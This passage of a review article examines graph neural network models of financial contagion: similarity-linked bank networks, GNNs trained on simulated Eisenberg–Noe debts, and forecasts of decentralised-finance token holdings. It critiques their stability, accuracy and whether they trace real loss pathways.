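| Gonon and colleagues | A simulated debt | How to divide bailout money | None, because the networks are artificial |
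| Balmaseda del Campo and colleagues | A connection in a simulated network | How important an institution is to the system | None, because the networks are artificial |
| Shu and colleagues | Tokens that one service holds and another issued | Future links and their sizes | System-wide figures for two collapses, but no pathway |

### Links based on similarity

Umeorah and Fadina study 29 large banks using quarterly data from 1998 to 2025. Their model predicts the next change in the price of credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure against a borrower's default. These prices were available for 17 of the banks.

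The weight of a similarity link between banks $i$ and $j$ depends on the distance between their financial characteristics $x$:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The link between two banks with almost identical accounts has a weight close to 1. A second set of links measures whether the banks' liquidity ratios moved together over the previous eight quarters. Each of these links has a weight of $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so even two uncorrelated banks get a weight of 0.5. The model keeps roughly the six strongest links of each type for each bank.

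*A Review on Graph Neural Network Methods in Financial Applications* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a graph that links nodes with similar features repeats information already in those features, which raises doubts about whether the graph is necessary.

Umeorah and Fadina identify what they call contagion channels by weakening one link at a time and measuring the change in predicted risk across the system. In recent data, the strongest liquidity channels cluster around the Swiss bank Julius Baer. The links represent similarity between banks, which is mutual, so the direction of the arrows in their charts comes from the model and not from records of who owed money to whom. Supervisors also cannot weaken these links as the test does, because they can limit a loan between two banks but cannot remove the correlation between the banks' liquidity ratios.

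Which links rank as most important also depends heavily on how the researchers set up the model. The table shows how many of the original top ten links of each type remained after one setting changed. $R^2$ measures accuracy, with 1 being perfect.

| Setting | $R^2$ | Similarity links still in the top ten | Liquidity links still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 quarters of history instead of 8 | 0.82 | 6 | 8 |
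| 10 quarters of history | 0.84 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 links per bank instead of 6 | 0.80 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 links per bank | 0.80 | 4 | 4 |
| Liquidity measured over 6 quarters instead of 8 | 0.80 | 5 | 1 |
| Liquidity measured over 10 quarters | 0.80 | 5 | 2 |

Measuring liquidity over six quarters instead of eight replaced nine of the top ten liquidity links without reducing the model's accuracy. Some change is expected because the new setting redefines the links, but a supervisor can't use the model's accuracy to decide which version to believe. The liquidity results only weakly support Umeorah and Fadina's conclusion that the transmission structure is broadly stable.

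It is also unclear how much the links help with prediction. The model had a mean squared error of 0.0309, compared with 0.0328 for assuming that prices would not change, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The model was significantly more accurate than the other trained models, but assuming no change also gave a lower error than any of them.

Umeorah and Fadina compare the model with past crises only indirectly. They report that it relies more on liquidity links in periods of stress. The average weight on these links rose from 0.496 before 2008 to 0.512 at the peak of the financial crisis and 0.533 during the pandemic. But it was also 0.513 in the calmer years from 2013 to 2019, so a gradual increase over time would explain much of the pattern. The study does not compare any individual link with a documented loss.

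### Models trained on simulated debts

In a simulation, researchers can make every link a real channel for losses. Gonon and colleagues use the Eisenberg–Noe model, which calculates how much each bank can pay when all debts fall due:

$$p_i = \min\left(\bar{\ell}_i,\; a_i + \sum_j \frac{\ell_{ji}}{\bar{\ell}_j}\, p_j\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the amount bank $i$ pays, $\bar{\ell}_i$ is the total it owes, $a_i$ is its other assets, and $\ell_{ji}$ is what bank $j$ owes it. The sum covers the banks that owe money. A bank pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise, it pays out everything it has, in proportion to what it owes each creditor.

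Suppose bank 1 owes 10 to bank 2 but has only 4, and bank 2 owes 10 to bank 3 and has 3. Bank 1 pays 4, so bank 2 has 7 and pays 7. If bank 1 had paid in full, bank 2 would have had 13 and could have paid its debt. We therefore know exactly how the loss spread, from bank 1 through bank 2 to bank 3. The cheapest way to ensure that everyone pays in full is to give 6 to bank 1.

Gonon and colleagues train GNNs to divide a fixed amount of bailout money among banks so as to minimize the remaining losses. The model outputs an amount for each bank, not a pathway. Supervisors may find this more useful than an explanation because they can use it directly to decide where to intervene.

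But a good answer doesn't show that the GNN has traced the route. In one experiment, Gonon and colleagues built networks of up to 100 banks for which they knew the best division of the money, including chains in which each bank owed the same amount to the next. The GNNs found the best division.

If the banks in such a chain have no other money, giving that amount to the first bank allows every bank to pay the next. In this type of GNN, a bank receives messages only from banks that owe it money, so the first bank receives none. The GNN could identify the first bank from that fact alone. A faithful explanation of its output would then leave out the other links, even though losses would have spread along them.

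Balmaseda del Campo and colleagues found that links can be very useful for prediction. They used GNNs to classify institutions by their importance to systemic risk, and measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. The GNNs scored an average of 94% higher than traditional machine learning on one network and 15% higher on another.

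Uddin cites the 94% figure as the strongest published evidence that graph structure improves the detection of financial risk. But as Shu and colleagues note, it comes from simulated networks. An institution's importance to the system depends on its connections, so we would expect a model that uses those connections to measure it better. But Uddin's distress label depends almost entirely on each bank's own accounts, so GNNs' success at measuring systemic importance doesn't show that links help predict which real banks will become distressed.

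### Recorded holdings in decentralised finance

Decentralised finance offers services such as lending and trading through blockchain programs called protocols. A protocol often holds tokens that another protocol issued. Lido, for instance, accepts deposits of the cryptocurrency ether and issues a token called stETH. Another protocol holds stETH and issues a token called wstETH, which a third protocol, Pendle, holds. If stETH lost value, the loss could pass along this chain to Pendle.

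Shu and colleagues use weekly data on more than 4,300 protocols from 2020 to 2025. These holdings are much better documented than loans between banks because blockchains are public, but the researchers still have to work out which protocol issued each token. They use existing records where they can and match some valuable tokens by hand. For the rest, they compare written descriptions of tokens and protocols, which could produce false links.

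The size of a link can also be misleading. Shu and colleagues infer flows between protocols from changes in the dollar value of their holdings, so a fall in a token's price can look like an outflow even if no tokens have moved. This problem would be worst in a crash, when the direction of losses matters most.

The DeXposure-FM model forecasts what the network will look like one to 12 weeks later. A separate tool then simulates how losses would spread through the forecast network.

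1. Choose a shock, such as a 50% loss at the largest protocol.
2. Divide that loss among the protocols exposed to it, in proportion to their exposure. If the loss is $100 million and one protocol has 60% of the exposure, it loses $60 million.
3. If a protocol's loss exceeds 10% of its assets, pass that loss on in the same way.
4. Stop when no more protocols cross the 10% threshold.

This approach needs no explainer because the simulator's rule specifies every step of the pathway. The rule is an assumption about how losses spread, but anyone can inspect and change it, unlike a rule hidden inside a GNN.

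The main accuracy test uses simulated rather than actual losses, comparing results on the forecast network with results on the network that later existed. On average, the forecast network gave less accurate results than the network from the week the forecast started, one or more weeks earlier. In the 20% of cases where this older network did worst, the forecast's error was smaller by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points of system-wide loss. That comparison favours the model, because almost any alternative would look better in cases chosen for the older network's largest errors.

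Shu and colleagues also examined two real collapses: the Terra/Luna cryptocurrencies in May 2022 and the FTX exchange in November 2022. For each, they trained a model only on earlier data and compared its forecasts with later measures of concentration and simulated losses. The total value held in the protocols fell by 36.5% around the Terra collapse, from $261.9 billion to $166.3 billion. It rose by 46.1% around the FTX collapse, and Shu and colleagues attributed the increase to customers moving money out of centralised exchanges.

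These comparisons don't test whether the model found the route of the losses. It could not have found the route from FTX, because FTX was a centralised exchange and its accounts are not in the data. A test is more feasible for Terra. Researchers could list the protocols that held its tokens before the collapse, predict which would lose money and in what order, and compare the prediction with blockchain records. They would need daily or hourly data, because weekly snapshots cannot show the order of losses within a week.
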